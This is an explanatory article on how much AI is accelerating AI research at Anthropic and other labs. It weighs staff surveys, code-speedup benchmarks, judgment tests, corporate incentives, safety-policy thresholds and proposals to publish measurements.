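Everyone could see the acceleration that began in 2024. Epoch AI found strong evidence of it on three of four measures of capability. Staff opinion about how much AI was speeding up their work would have been a poor guide, because the acceleration seems to have come mainly from reasoning models. Anthropic's staff also later estimated that AI was making them only about 20% more productive at the time.

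Anthropic also repeats the same tests on new models, which doesn't rely on people's impressions of their own speed. In one test, Claude has to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Speedup is unusually easy to measure, so the result doesn't show that Claude is equally good at other parts of research.

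In another test, closer to everyday judgment, Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude model that knew how the session ended preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's in 51% of cases, and Mythos Preview's in 64%. Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so this doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than its researchers. The increase between the two models is more informative, though with 129 cases it is only just larger than chance would easily explain.

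### Incentives and other companies

Anthropic's staff and managers have reasons to exaggerate AI's effect. An investor who believes Claude is accelerating its own development will pay more for Anthropic's shares, and researchers may enjoy feeling they work at ten times their old speed. Concern about safety can also lead them to exaggerate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, and evidence of rapid acceleration makes that call more persuasive.

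But Anthropic also had a reason to report a small effect. Its safety policy requires it to recognise "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" once it observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate and can plausibly attribute this to AI. In April it said AI's effect was well short of a doubling, and in August it said the effect was still less than a doubling. It then wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic had already met it. The company's official statements were more cautious than its staff polls and, by August, probably too cautious, so a forecaster who expected it only to exaggerate would have misread them.

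The redactions protect Anthropic from competitors but also make its claims impossible to check. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged this and wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He added that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. He has full access to the data, so a researcher voting with an emoji is unlikely to know either.

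Other companies have published much less evidence. OpenAI has measured how often coding agents complete tasks in its own research, and Google reports that AI generates half of its new code. Neither figure is a staff estimate of uplift, and neither shows whether the company's models are improving faster. No other company seems to have published a series of staff surveys comparable to Anthropic's, which is itself inconsistent.

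If METR's judgment of the hidden evidence is right, one company's experience shows that AI can substantially speed up AI research, but not how much faster the whole field is moving. Anthropic may have adopted agents earlier than its rivals or recovered from an unusually slow period, and the estimate of 1.4 times for all developers doesn't rule out either. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also points out that most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the acceleration may be smaller in messier work.

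Anthropic has since proposed that companies publish measurements instead of impressions. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests reporting how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee agents, and how companies divide their computing power. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the first result. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and check such numbers. Forecasters would also benefit from knowing when most employees first get access to each new model. Without that date, they can't tell whether a change in staff opinion came before a gain in capability or a few weeks after staff started using a better model.
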